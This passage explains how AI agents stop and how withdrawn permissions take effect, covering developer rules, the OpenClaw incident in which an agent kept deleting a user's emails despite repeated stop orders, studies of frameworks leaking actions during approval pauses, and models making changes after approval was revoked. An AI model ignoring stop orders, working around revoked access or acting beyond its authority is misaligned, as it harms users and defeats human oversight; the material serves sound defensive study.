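Ana can also check whether the agent followed a fixed rule, because she can see whether it stopped even though she can't see its estimate. A commenter under *Claude's new constitution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that once a developer gives an AI system complicated goals, its failure to cooperate is no longer a clear warning sign. Similarly, if the agent may override Ana whenever it has good enough reasons, every override will come with reasons, so an override won't be a clear sign to her that something is wrong.

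Milli and colleagues' result is the best reason to keep the rule narrow. The rule covers orders to stop and withdrawals of access, not every instruction Ana gives. If the agent stops when it shouldn't have, she can usually still do the thing herself, but the €5,000 it sends on a mistaken instruction may be gone for good.

### The developers' published rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, lists among its risks an assistant that misunderstands its task, for example by deleting all of a user's files when she asks it to clean up her desktop. OpenAI added two principles for agents in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The first is that the assistant may act only within a scope that the user has agreed to, explicitly or by implication, much as a consultant works to a contract. This scope covers permitted actions, subgoals and costs.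 The second is that the assistant should keep irreversible actions to a minimum, disclose them, and prefer reversible approaches.

The Spec also forbids the model to adopt goals of its own, including evading shutdown. When an instruction seems to work against the user's wider aims, the assistant should say so and then respect her decision. OpenAI's notes on its August 2026 revision mention no change to the two agent principles. The September 2025 update also set out an order of authority in which a developer's instructions rank above a user's. A developer's instruction to finish every job could therefore conflict with Ana's "stop" in the chat, unless one of the Spec's higher rules gives hers priority.

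Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) deals more directly with disagreement. Anthropic's model, Claude, may raise concerns in the conversation, propose an alternative, ask for further authorization or decline to take part, but it must not deceive, sabotage or resist being shut down. Anthropic wants this commitment to hold even when Claude has no doubt about its own judgment. Claude might be right, and might even know it, but the people relying on it don't have the same evidence and still need to be able to trust it. The commitment is mainly about human oversight of powerful AI, a much larger matter than one person's mailbox, but Ana also needs to be able to trust her agent without having the same evidence.

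The constitution also says that a pause for confirmation is most useful just before a destructive step. It says Claude should preferably raise concerns before starting a task, because abandoning it halfway can do more harm than finishing it or never starting.

Models don't follow these documents perfectly. OpenAI measured compliance with the Model Spec at 72 percent for GPT-4o, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those scores cover everything from tone to safety, with no separate figure for stopping.

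### How to stop

Once Ana revokes a grant, the agent starts nothing new under it. Scheduled tasks that depend on the grant count as new, so Friday's receipt collection does not run. The agent also does not take one last useful step, such as downloading the rest of the mailbox in case it needs the messages later.

The agent also doesn't look for another way to get the same access. Researchers and users have seen agents work around a block to finish a task. Another route is off limits if it would give the agent what Ana has just taken away. If she has revoked its access to her mail, the agent can still pay bills from her bank account, but it can't have another agent read the mail for it.

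"The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) offers little protection against an agent that puts off stopping so it can learn more. The paper acknowledges that if the robot can learn about the human's wishes in some other way, it may do best to disable the switch, find out, and then decide. Ana's agent might have a token that works for another half hour after she revokes access, and her latest messages might explain why she revoked it. Reading them would make the agent better informed, but she has just forbidden it to read them.

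An agent ordered to stop partway through a task should stop at the nearest safe stopping point, where it causes nothing further to happen and Ana can take over. It may take a closing step, such as canceling an email queued for the next morning, only if it still has the access that step needs and the step commits her to nothing new. The rule requires the nearest point because an agent that disagrees with the order could otherwise decide that the safest place to stop is the end of the task.

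The agent then tells Ana what it has finished, what it has not, and what will happen automatically if nobody acts, starting with the most urgent deadline. If it thinks she is making a mistake, it can explain why once, in the same message, with the relevant facts, including any that support her decision. It must stop promptly, before raising the objection. It also should not choose a non-refundable booking earlier in the task to make her reluctant to cancel, because that weakens her ability to stop it.

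### A house move and a bill

Ana is moving on Saturday, and her agent has been making the arrangements. On Wednesday evening she writes, "Stop working on the move, I'll do the rest." She gives no reason. All her accounts are still connected, so the agent could continue.

| Open item | State on Wednesday evening | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Van | Booked, with free cancellation until noon on Thursday | Leaves the booking alone and puts the deadline at the top of its report |
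| Electricity | The old contract ends on Saturday, and the new flat has none | Orders nothing and warns her that the flat may have no power |
| Change-of-address emails | Six of fourteen sent, two more queued for Thursday morning | Cancels the two in the queue and lists the eight people who haven't heard |
| Building manager's form | Half filled in on a website | Saves the draft if the site allows it and submits nothing |

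Canceling the van would be a new decision about the move, even if it seems cautious, and Ana's message suggests that she still wants to go. The electricity is harder. The agent is probably right that she needs a contract, and it could order one in a minute. But the landlord may supply the power, or the move may be falling through, and Ana can read a warning as quickly as the agent could place the order. The agent could have avoided the gap by arranging the new contract before ending the old one. An agent that might have to stop at any moment should do its tasks in an order that leaves few points where stopping would cause problems.

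The bill is for €140 and due at midnight, and paying late costs €15. If Ana revokes the agent's access to her bank at 9 p.m., the agent does not pay. It immediately tells her how much is due, to whom and by when, so that she can pay the bill herself. Under the earlier comparison for doubtful stop orders, not paying is the better choice if the chance that she wants this payment stopped is above 15/155, or about 10 percent. That chance must be well above 10 percent when she has just revoked the agent's access.

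The result is different if she has revoked only the agent's access to her mail, where it found the bill that afternoon. The agent still has her permission to pay bills of up to €200, and it doesn't need the mailbox to pay this one. But she may be losing confidence in the agent altogether. So at nine it should tell her that it plans to pay the bill at eleven under her existing permission, and pay it then unless she objects.

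Now suppose the payment is an insurance premium, Ana has revoked the bank access, and missing the deadline would lose her €3,000. The same comparison would favor paying unless the agent were about 96 percent sure that she wanted the payment stopped. The rule still forbids paying, even though this could cost her the €3,000, because she can make the payment herself in two minutes once she has the warning. If the agent can't reach her in time, the choice is harder and depends largely on what she agreed to in advance.

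### Summer Yue's inbox

All of this assumes that the agent receives the order and retains it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described a case in which this assumption failed. Willison (2026), a programmer, reproduced her posts on his blog with a description of her screenshot.

Yue had been running OpenClaw on a Mac mini and talking to it through WhatsApp. For weeks it had sorted a small test inbox well, and she came to trust it. She then asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

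The real inbox was far larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and both the conversation and everything the agent reads count toward that limit. When the space fills up, OpenClaw replaces older material with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. Yue concluded that her instruction to wait was lost in that step, though the agent still had the task of clearing out the inbox.

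The agent began trashing everything older than February 15 that was not on its list of messages to keep. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what was going on. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW", but the deletions continued. She could not stop them from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini, where she killed all the processes, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* recounts.

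Afterwards Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction. According to Landymore, in *Meta’s Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, it replied that it remembered the instruction and had violated it by trashing or archiving hundreds of emails without her approval. This doesn't fit well with Yue's explanation that the instruction had disappeared. But a model's reply is weak evidence about the cause, because the model composes it afterwards from whatever is then in the conversation, including her question. Yue was not certain of the whole explanation either. She had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed one.

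The public evidence consists of Yue's posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer raised the possibility that none of it was real. The magazine also reported another user's claim that a message containing only the word "stop" would have halted the agent. Yue had used the word only inside longer messages. If the claim is right, OpenClaw had a working stop command, but the messages a frightened user would naturally type didn't trigger it.

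There is no evidence that the agent considered and rejected Yue's order, so a better-reasoned rule about obedience would not have saved her emails. Her limit existed only in the conversation, while the agent's mailbox permissions allowed deletion the whole time. Afterwards the agent wrote the rule into its memory file, which would survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. This helps, but the model still has to read the rule and follow it. If the agent had only had permission to read mail, the mail host would have blocked the first deletion even if the agent had forgotten her limit.

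## Making a withdrawal take effect on actions already under way

Even if an agent stops the moment Ana tells it to, she may still see new effects afterwards, because the model has already handed part of the work to other systems. At 10:05 on a Friday, she revokes the agent's access to her mailbox on her mail host's page. The agent starts nothing new, but five things are still under way.

| In motion at 10:05 | Why it can still have an effect | What would stop it |
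|---|---|---|
| An access token issued at 10:00 for one hour | A server that looks only at the expiry time accepts it until 11:00 | A check with the part of the host that issued it |
| A token check from 10:04 | One of the host's servers saved the answer and reuses it for ten minutes | Clearing the saved answer |
| An email scheduled for 10:30 | The host checked the token when it accepted the email and may not check again | Canceling the scheduled email |
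| A sub-agent looking for a hotel invoice | It has a token of its own | Revoking that token too |
| An email handed over for delivery at 10:04 | It is on its way to the recipient | Nothing |

The email from 10:04 is past its commit point, the moment after which neither the agent nor its tool can undo an action. Ana can only send a correction. The other actions in the table can still be stopped, but only if software checks her permission again before they take effect.

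### What ending a token ends

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), also known as RFC 7009, defines a standard way to cancel an OAuth token. The client, here the agent provider's software, can report that it no longer needs a token. It sends the report to an address at the authorization server, which is the part of the mail host that issues tokens. The standard covers the case where Ana presses "disconnect" in the agent's settings and the provider notifies the host. If she removes the agent on the host's own page, the host can end the grant without a message from the provider.

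A server that follows the standard must support revoking refresh tokens. Support for revoking access tokens is only recommended, so a host can comply and still leave an access token valid for the rest of its hour. The last draft before publication, which Lodderstedt edited, recommends that a server able to revoke both kinds revoke a grant's access tokens when it revokes the grant's refresh token. Under that draft, invalidation is immediate, though the draft allows for a delay during which only some of a host's servers have received notice of it.

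Many access tokens carry a signature and an expiry time, which lets a service check them without contacting the issuer. This is fast, but the service cannot tell a revoked token from a valid one.

Shorter-lived tokens expire sooner after a withdrawal. If withdrawals come at random moments, a one-hour token has 30 minutes left on average, and a five-minute token has two and a half. Shorter lifetimes also mean more traffic for the host, since an agent that works around the clock needs 288 five-minute tokens a day instead of 24 one-hour tokens.

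Alternatively, the company that learns of a change can tell the others. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, published final specifications for this in September 2025. *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) explains that the Shared Signals Framework delivers messages called security event tokens, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines types of events that the messages can report. The CAEP specification, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), describes transmitters that send continuous updates to cooperating receivers, which can then reduce a user's access.

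API Evangelist gives the example of an employee who loses his job forty minutes into a token's one-hour lifetime. The token keeps working for another twenty minutes unless a signal arrives and the receiver acts on it sooner. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) describes use cases for three events: a revoked session, a changed credential and a device that has stopped meeting security requirements. A revoked session is the closest to Ana's case.

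CAEP helps Ana only if the companies at both ends have set it up. If a message is lost, the token keeps working, so tokens still need an expiry time. A signal about a session also can't stop the email scheduled for 10:30 unless the host has recorded which grant authorized it.

Some delay will remain in any such system, and *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) suggests budgeting for it. Suppose an agent performs *v* operations a minute, a service relies on an old check for up to *TTL* minutes, and news of a withdrawal takes *δ* minutes to arrive. Then up to *v* × (*TTL* + *δ*) operations can go through after the withdrawal. At two operations a minute, with five-minute checks and a one-minute delay, the maximum is twelve. Ana might accept twelve more searches of her inbox but not twelve more payments, so a service should make a fresh check before any action it can't undo.

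### Pauses that cover only part of a run

The agent's own software can also let actions through after permission is withdrawn. Developers usually build an agent on a framework, a library that runs the model's loop and includes controls for requesting approval, canceling a run and setting time limits. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether these controls do what their names suggest. Research on this problem is very new, and the main papers, including *Stop Means Stop* and *VERA*, are preprints.

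Khan sets four conditions for a true stop:

1. While a run waits for the user's decision, none of its actions that need approval takes effect.
2. An action that the user rejects never takes effect.
3. When a run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
4. Once the user has seen that a run was canceled or timed out, nothing further from it takes effect.

All four conditions apply at the commit point, so a canceled agent may go on drafting an email for a few seconds but must not send it. The frameworks' makers never promised these conditions in a formal specification. Khan infers them from the names of the controls and from documentation such as LangGraph's, which describes pausing the whole workflow.

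The tests used small programs without a language model. Each program contained one control and one stand-in for a real action, and a log recorded when the action happened. None of the six frameworks met the whole contract.

| Framework | Another action took effect during an approval pause | A finished action ran again on resuming | An action took effect after cancellation | An action took effect after a reported timeout |
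|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No approval step before an action | Not tested | Yes | No, but the error came only after the action had landed |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The cancellation failures in the five Python frameworks involved tools running on a separate thread. Three of the frameworks canceled cleanly when the tool was written so that Python could interrupt it. Ana cannot tell which kind of tool her agent is using.

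Khan ranks the approval failure as the most serious. Suppose Ana's agent decides, in a single step, to pay the plumber €180 and to email him that the money is on its way. The payment needs her approval, so the framework pauses that branch and asks her. The email is on another branch and goes out while she is still reading the question. Even if she refuses the payment, the email has already gone to the plumber. The result is worse if the other branch contains a second payment.

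To find out exactly when this happens, Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows through LangGraph, which carries out work in rounds. All 577 actions scheduled for the same round as the approval request went ahead during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later rounds went ahead, nor did any of the 363 actions that followed the approval on its own branch. Ana can't prevent the stray action by answering faster, because it finishes in the same round as the approval request.

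Repeated actions have a simpler cause. LangGraph restarts an interrupted step from the beginning, so a step that charges a card and then asks for approval will charge the card again when the user answers. Three other frameworks avoid this by saving completed work, which suggests developers can fix at least this failure inside a framework.

### How often live models trigger the leak

An approval leak happens only when a model puts a consequential action in the same turn as other calls. Khan gave four live models three tasks chosen because they tend to produce this pattern, and ran each model 300 times with LangGraph. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's chat model. Whenever a model produced the pattern, the action took effect during the pause. GPT-4o had similar results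 on two other frameworks, with 121 leaks in 300 runs on LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 on LangGraph.js.

Those tasks were meant to expose the fault, which Khan calls latent on everyday tasks based on results from τ-bench, an independent set of retail and airline customer-service tasks. There, the two models tested mostly looked things up in parallel and then made changes one at a time. In 71 batches of calls that included an action needing approval, neither model combined such an action with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o put two consequential changes in one batch in 9 of its 52 cases, and Claude never did.

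A model's behavior depends on the task, though. When Khan gave GPT-4o five kinds of task with two independent consequential steps, such as publishing something and announcing it, the model issued both steps together in all 500 runs. Such tasks are fairly common in τ-bench, where 45 of 115 retail tasks require at least two changes. Newer models may behave differently from GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but a framework whose safety depends on the model's behavior can become less safe when the model is updated.

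Public bug trackers offer some support, with Khan finding thirteen reports of related failures. Six involve repeated execution on resuming, two involve runs that continued after cancellation, and five involve the handling of several approval requests at once. No user reported that an action had taken effect while they were deciding, though a user might not notice. The tests also provide no direct evidence about hosted agents such as Muse and dots, because Khan could only examine software that runs on a tester's own machine.

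### A gate outside the framework

Khan's proposed repair, SoundGate, is a small separate program that every outgoing action has to pass. Before a tool sends an email or captures a payment, it submits the action to the gate under the name of its run and a fixed name for the action itself. The gate then applies these rules in order:

1. If the user has canceled the run, refuse.
2. If the same action has already gone through, refuse it as a duplicate.
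3. If the user has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval and has none yet, hold it.
5. Otherwise, release it.

A hold affects only that action, so the agent can keep reading while Ana thinks. In the same 1,200 live runs, the gate let no action through during a pause. It also refused no legitimate changes in Khan's τ-bench runs and added about a millisecond to each.

All this assumes complete mediation, meaning that no action can reach the outside world except through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, its actions go out unchecked. Khan's stricter setup has the operating system block every network address except the gate's, so a forgotten tool fails with an error on first use. Meta claims a similar position for Muse's Sentinel. For an agent with a browser, the gate would probably also need to tell reliably whether a click buys something.

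The software must use the same name for an action each time it tries it, or the gate can't detect duplicates. If the gate goes down, the tools must treat that as a refusal, which could leave a bill unpaid. The gate also can't recall a payment it has already released.

Another gap is that the gate records only the cancellations and rejections sent to it. If Ana approved an action at 9:00 and withdrew the underlying permission somewhere else at 9:30, the gate would still release the action at 9:31.

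### Commit-time authorization

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) deals with this gap. In its opening example, an agent prepares a software release, and someone then revokes the release's only approval. A service that checks only the release files still publishes them, because they haven't changed.

Santos-Grueiro's rule, commit-time authorization, is that at the moment of the effect at least one complete and current justification must cover exactly that effect. For the €180 payment to the plumber, the justification would have five parts:

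1. Ana's approval of this payment still stands.
2. The facts behind her approval still hold. The invoice, for example, is the version she saw.
3. Anything that had to happen first has happened, such as the plumber confirming that the job is done.
4. The payment about to go out matches the one she approved, including the payee, the amount and the account.
5. The task that the payment belongs to is still live.

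The approval and the match with the actual request are always required. The other parts apply where the policy for that kind of action requires them.

The agent proposes the payment and names the approvals it relies on, but it cannot write or change the evidence. A monitor called CommitGate collects signed statements from the systems that hold the facts and looks for one approval that passes every test. The service carrying out the payment makes the final check in the same indivisible operation as the payment itself. Otherwise, Ana could withdraw her approval after a successful check but before the money left, and the payment would still go through.

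All the parts have to belong to the same approval. Suppose Ana approves the plumber's €180 invoice, and he then replaces it with one for €195. She approves the new invoice too, but then withdraws that second approval. A system that checked each part separately would find that the €180 approval was still live and that the €195 approval matched the current invoice, so it would pay €195 even though Ana had withdrawn her approval for that amount. Santos-Grueiro prevents this by requiring every signed statement to name the approval it belongs to. A check like this still passes any approval that Ana has forgotten to withdraw.

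Checking the approval and making the payment in one indivisible step is difficult when different companies hold the approval and the money. Instead, the system holding the approval issues a reservation valid for one use, for one exact action and for a short time, and the paying service uses it up as it pays. The reservation can remain valid after the approval is withdrawn. If it lasts *τ* seconds and each company's clock is within *ε* seconds of the correct time, the payment can happen up to *τ* + 2*ε* seconds after the reservation was issued. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to half a second, the maximum delay is eleven seconds.

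Much shorter reservations seem workable. In tests on cloud machines with sixteen simultaneous requests for different targets, about 96 percent of requests finished within a reservation of a tenth of a second, and nearly all within three tenths. If the bank supported the scheme, a provider could therefore keep the delay after a withdrawal under a second.

Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 security advisories, the notices in which software makers describe flaws they have fixed, from the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code and from OpenClaw. In 12 of them, the software did something the approval had never covered, although nothing had changed in the meantime. OpenClaw, for example, ran a command on a different machine from the one it was approved for. In the other 5, an approval survived a change that should have ended it, as when someone rewrote a script after the user had approved it. In the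 only one close to Ana's situation, OpenClaw carried out a queued action after someone had tightened the policy that allowed it.

The advisories show that real products have had these faults, but not how common the faults are, because 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw and Santos-Grueiro chose which kinds of flaw to include.

### What models do when an approval disappears

Such checks may still be necessary even when a model respects withdrawals. Santos-Grueiro tested five models on 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as an update to a support ticket. Each agent had instructions to make the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the approval was withdrawn or one of the conditions changed. The agent received no notice, received a factual notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status.

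The table counts the runs (out of 36 unless otherwise stated) in which the agent finished the task by making a change it no longer had authority to make. In these runs, the service did not itself check whether the agent still had authority.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
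| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's system refused many of the requests as possible cyber misuse, so its remaining runs are a selected group.

With no signal of the change, all five models went ahead in most cases. In 22 of the 36 cases, including every withdrawn approval, the agent could not have discovered the change with its ordinary tools, so going ahead was not a failing in the model. In the other 14, rereading the record would have revealed the change, but GPT still went ahead in 8 and Sonnet in 9.

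A notice nearly eliminated the problem for GPT, Fable and Sonnet. It helped Gemma and Qwen less, though 12 of Qwen's 15 failures happened because it sent the change together with the preparation for it, before a notice could arrive. The status tool helped only models that used it. GPT looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet did so in 12.

So if Ana withdraws a permission, her provider should tell the model at once rather than rely on a page the agent could consult. But even immediate notice fails if the model gets no turn before the action happens, because it then has no chance to follow the duty to stop. In LangChain, another popular framework, the model requests an action, a person approves it later, and the software then carries it out without checking again. Santos-Grueiro set up 25 runs in which the facts would change during that wait. Of these, 23 reached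 the change, and all 28 pending actions went through without authority.

A service that checked authority at the commit point let none of these changes through. That result follows from the design, because the service applied the same rule that the study used to define unauthorized changes. The agents' behavior after a refusal is more informative. In a separate test, agents fixed software bugs and then tried to publish the fix to a live system after their approval to do so had been silently revoked. After the refusal, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to a test system in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. They had separate permission for the test system, and their instructions named it as the fallback, so they were not working around the withdrawal.

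These are small studies of invented tasks, most of them run once per condition. They also show a problem with how developers measure agents. In three τ-bench tasks, Santos-Grueiro revoked the customer's permission just before the agent's first change. Four of the models made the change anyway in every run, and the benchmark's scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final state of the database.

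### When two agents share a sub-agent

Withdrawals are harder to trace when agents pass permissions to each other. Suppose Ana now has a household agent and a work agent, and both have authorized the same booking agent. The booking agent reserves trains and rooms, and it passes hotel requests to a hotel agent run by another company. The household agent then withdraws its authorization.

The rule that Liu and colleagues propose in *VERA* is to revoke exactly those agents that had a valid chain of authorization from the user before the withdrawal and have none after it. Draw an arrow from Ana to each agent she authorizes, and from each agent to the agents it authorizes in turn. Call this diagram *G*, and let reach(*G*) be the set of agents that someone can get to from Ana by following the arrows. If *e* is the withdrawn arrow, the agents to revoke are

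reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*),

that is, everything in the first set that is missing from the second. Without the household agent's arrow, a path still runs from Ana through the work agent to the booking agent and on to the hotel agent. Neither loses its authority.

Simpler methods revoke too much or too little. A full cascade revokes the booking agent and everything below it, so Ana's business trip falls through because her household agent no longer needs a hotel. Liu and colleagues call this over-revocation. Under-revocation is the opposite error. If the work agent had never authorized the booking agent, both the booking agent and the hotel agent should lose their authority. But a provider that can revoke only its own agents would stop the booking agent and leave the other company's hotel agent active.

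Now suppose that both of Ana's agents withdraw at the same moment. If the software checks each withdrawal separately against the original diagram, it finds each time that the path through the other agent remains, so it revokes nobody, even though no path is left. The software has to either remove both arrows before it looks for surviving paths, or handle the withdrawals in sequence and update the diagram in between. In random diagrams with many shared agents, Liu and colleagues found that combining separate results missed at least one agent in about 21 percent of the sets of withdrawals they tried.

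They also recorded workflows in LangGraph and replayed 1,960 single withdrawals. A full cascade revoked the right agents in 35.7 percent of cases, and a cascade confined to one company did so in 49 percent. They designed the workflows themselves, so the figures illustrate the two errors but don't show how often Ana would encounter them. The calculation takes about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents, although checking the signatures on all the authorizations takes about half a second.

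The rule assumes that any one valid path is enough. That works for two agents that can each use a booking service on their own, but not for the joint account, where Ben's objection should suspend the agent's payments even though Ana still approves them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that policies requiring every approval, or a certain number of them, need a different rule. The software also has to apply the calculation to each permission separately. If the household agent allowed hotel bookings and the work agent allowed only trains, the booking agent should still be able to book trains but no longer hotels.

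OAuth has no standard way to do any of this. Chen and Su (2026) point out in *OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* that revoking a parent agent's token under RFC 7009 leaves its sub-agents' tokens valid. They propose a request that names an agent and specifies how many levels of sub-agents to revoke with it, from none to all. The request could also suspend access for a set number of seconds or remove particular scopes, and the reply would list the agents affected and any failures. Ana could then narrow or pause a permission without revoking the whole grant and starting again.

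The proposal is an individual draft by two China Mobile employees, and the Internet Engineering Task Force has not adopted it. Its security section reads "TBD", and that version was due to expire on October 29, 2026. The proposal specifies the agent to revoke but has no field for a single authorization between two agents. To end the household agent's use of the booking agent, someone would therefore have to revoke the booking agent's tokens or scopes, including any that came from the work agent.

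### Showing that nothing is left

VERA determines which agents keep their authority, but it doesn't cover work they have already started. Before withdrawing, the household agent might have asked the booking agent to hold a family room for the weekend. The booking agent keeps its authority through the work agent, so the hold could still turn into a paid booking that nobody now authorizes.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose a test for leftovers of this kind, which they call root-scoped quiescence. It asks whether anything can still take effect under one particular permission after its withdrawal. Other work may continue. There are three possible answers:

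- Yes, something can still happen, such as the hotel hold.
- No, every route to a new effect is closed.
- Nobody can show it either way, because evidence is missing or contradictory.

To reach a "no", the system first records the withdrawal and stops issuing new authority under the old permission. Each service then blocks new effects under that permission and accounts for everything it has already accepted, including queued jobs and reservations. Finally, the system compares the messages services have sent one another with those received. Without this check, the booking company could truthfully report that it had nothing left to send, and the hotel company that it had nothing waiting, while a request was still in transit between them.

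Even if the booking agent still has some authority, it can continue booking the family room only if the work agent's permission independently covers the room and the system explicitly moves the booking to that permission.

Zhu and Wang explain why the usual signs that an action has stopped don't prove that it has. A cancellation message shows only that a service received the request or tried to act on it. A program's exit shows only that that one program has ended, and a revoked token shows only that its issuer no longer accepts it. All three can occur while a job queued at another company is still waiting to turn a reservation into a purchase. Their software gave the expected answer in all 17 test cases, but the tests involved no real outside services.

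A timeout never counts as a "no", and the answer stays unknown if a service offers no way to check its pending work, block it or confirm that it has ended. Ana's settings page should therefore show more than "disconnected". It could show that her mailbox is closed to the agent, the 10:30 email is canceled, and the hotel company has not confirmed that it released the room, with the number to call.

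## Data the agent keeps after access ends

Once Ana closes her mailbox to the agent, it can't read anything new, but it still has what it already read. Her mail host can't remove those copies, because they are on the agent provider's computers. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, said in the Los Angeles Times that an agent connected to a credit card takes in the whole transaction history almost at once, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen.

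### What remains after Ana disconnects her mail

Suppose the agent has had access to Ana's mailbox for a year. In one message, her friend Mara wrote that she would have surgery in May and asked Ana to keep it to herself. The agent read the message and moved a dinner planned for the week of the surgery.

| What remains | Example | What deleting it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Copied messages | Mara's email, a folder of invoices | Removing the files |
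| Summaries | "Second week of May: Mara in hospital, dinner moved" | Finding every summary the model wrote with the email in view |
| Facts in memory | "Mara can't travel until July", which nobody ever wrote | Knowing which messages the model inferred it from |
| Search index | A numerical version of each email, used to search by meaning | Rebuilding the index without it |
| Logs and backups | The agent's past tool calls, last night's copy of its disk | Editing the logs and waiting for old backups to expire |
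| Data passed to tools and people | A year of receipts at the expense company | Asking the recipient |
| Training data | Conversations the provider used to improve a model | Removing them from the data set, and perhaps retraining the model |

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, point out that someone who obtains the numbers in such an index can recover much of the original text. They also read the code of mem0, an open-source memory program for agents, and found that its delete function saves a deleted memory's text in a history table.

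Data is hardest to erase once a model has been trained on it. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), an audit of chatbot memory, quotes draft guidance in which the UK's privacy regulator warns that erasing someone's data may be impossible without retraining or deleting the model.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats withdrawal and erasure separately, and the UK has kept largely the same rules. Under Article 7(3), a person can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful, so if the agent lawfully read Ana's bank statements in April, that reading is still lawful after she withdraws consent in June. But the GDPR counts storage as processing, so the provider needs a legal ground for keeping the statements after June.

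Article 17(1)(b) of the GDPR requires the controller, the party that decides why and how to process the data, to erase it without undue delay if the person has withdrawn consent and there is no other legal ground for the processing. Although Ana clicked on a consent screen, her provider may rely on its contract with her instead of her consent, in which case Article 17(1)(b) doesn't help her. Article 17(1)(a) may still help, because it requires erasure of data that is no longer necessary for its purpose. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2024 that a controller can have a duty to erase data even when nobody has asked it to.

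Article 17(3) lists exceptions, which apply only as far as the processing is necessary:

- freedom of expression and information;
- a legal obligation on the controller, or a public task;
- public health;
- archiving in the public interest, research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair;
- legal claims.

An agent provider is most likely to invoke legal obligations or legal claims.

Article 19 requires a controller that erases data under Article 17 to tell each recipient of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If Ana asks, the controller must also tell her who the recipients were. The controller doesn't have to check that the recipients erased the data.

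Ana may have no such duties herself. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a person's purely personal or household activities, which probably covers an agent that sorts her private mail. It doesn't cover her clients' invoices, which she handles as part of her self-employed work. It doesn't cover the provider either, since Recital 18, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, says the regulation applies to companies that provide the means to process personal data for household activities.

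Mara has rights of her own, although she never dealt with the provider. Article 17(1)(b) doesn't help her, because she gave no consent to withdraw. If the provider relies on its legitimate interests, she can object, and it must then erase the data unless it has overriding grounds to keep it. News of surgery is also health data, which needs a further justification from a short list, few of which fit a friend's email. In practice, Mara probably doesn't know that an agent has read her message.

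Meta says that Muse does not link information about non-users to any Meta account, or store it in a way that lets Meta reasonably identify them. This protects Mara from profiling, but it could make her data harder to erase. Under Article 11, a controller that can show it can't identify Mara doesn't have to act on her erasure request unless she supplies information that identifies her.

### What the providers promise

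Muse's users can see and edit what it remembers, tell it to forget a topic or a person, or reset it, which Meta says deletes all their Muse data. Disconnecting a service is a separate control, and Meta doesn't promise in its UK announcement that this deletes what Muse has already saved. A reset should be fairly thorough because the user's data is on the same virtual machine as the agent, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy*. But to remove her mail this way, Ana would have to delete everything else the agent has saved.

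Meta also uses interactions with Muse to improve its AI unless the user turns the setting off. It says it first removes details such as names and phone numbers, and leaves out interactions containing private messages such as emails. If Muse turns Mara's email into a note about her recovery, it is unclear whether a later conversation that uses the note counts as containing a private message.

OpenAI's dots also keep what they saved from a disconnected app. Turning off memory sharing between dots and ChatGPT doesn't automatically delete what the agent has already received, according to the Los Angeles Times. Users can ask OpenAI to delete their personal information, though their rights depend on where they live.

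OpenClaw's users can delete its files from their own machines, but if they use a model hosted by a company, that company has also received the text.

### Tests of whether deletion works

Jarin and colleagues tested five commercial products in June and July 2026. They invented two people, gave each 83 personal details, and disclosed the details in conversations on free accounts. They then deleted the chats and saved memories through each product's own controls, waited 48 hours, and asked about the details directly and indirectly. ChatGPT still gave the right detail in 17.8 percent of its answers, the companion chatbot Replika in 15.4 percent, Microsoft's Copilot in 10.4 percent, Google's Gemini in 3.7 percent and Claude in 2.1 percent. Gemini's documented option to delete all memories was missing, so the researchers could delete only the chats there.

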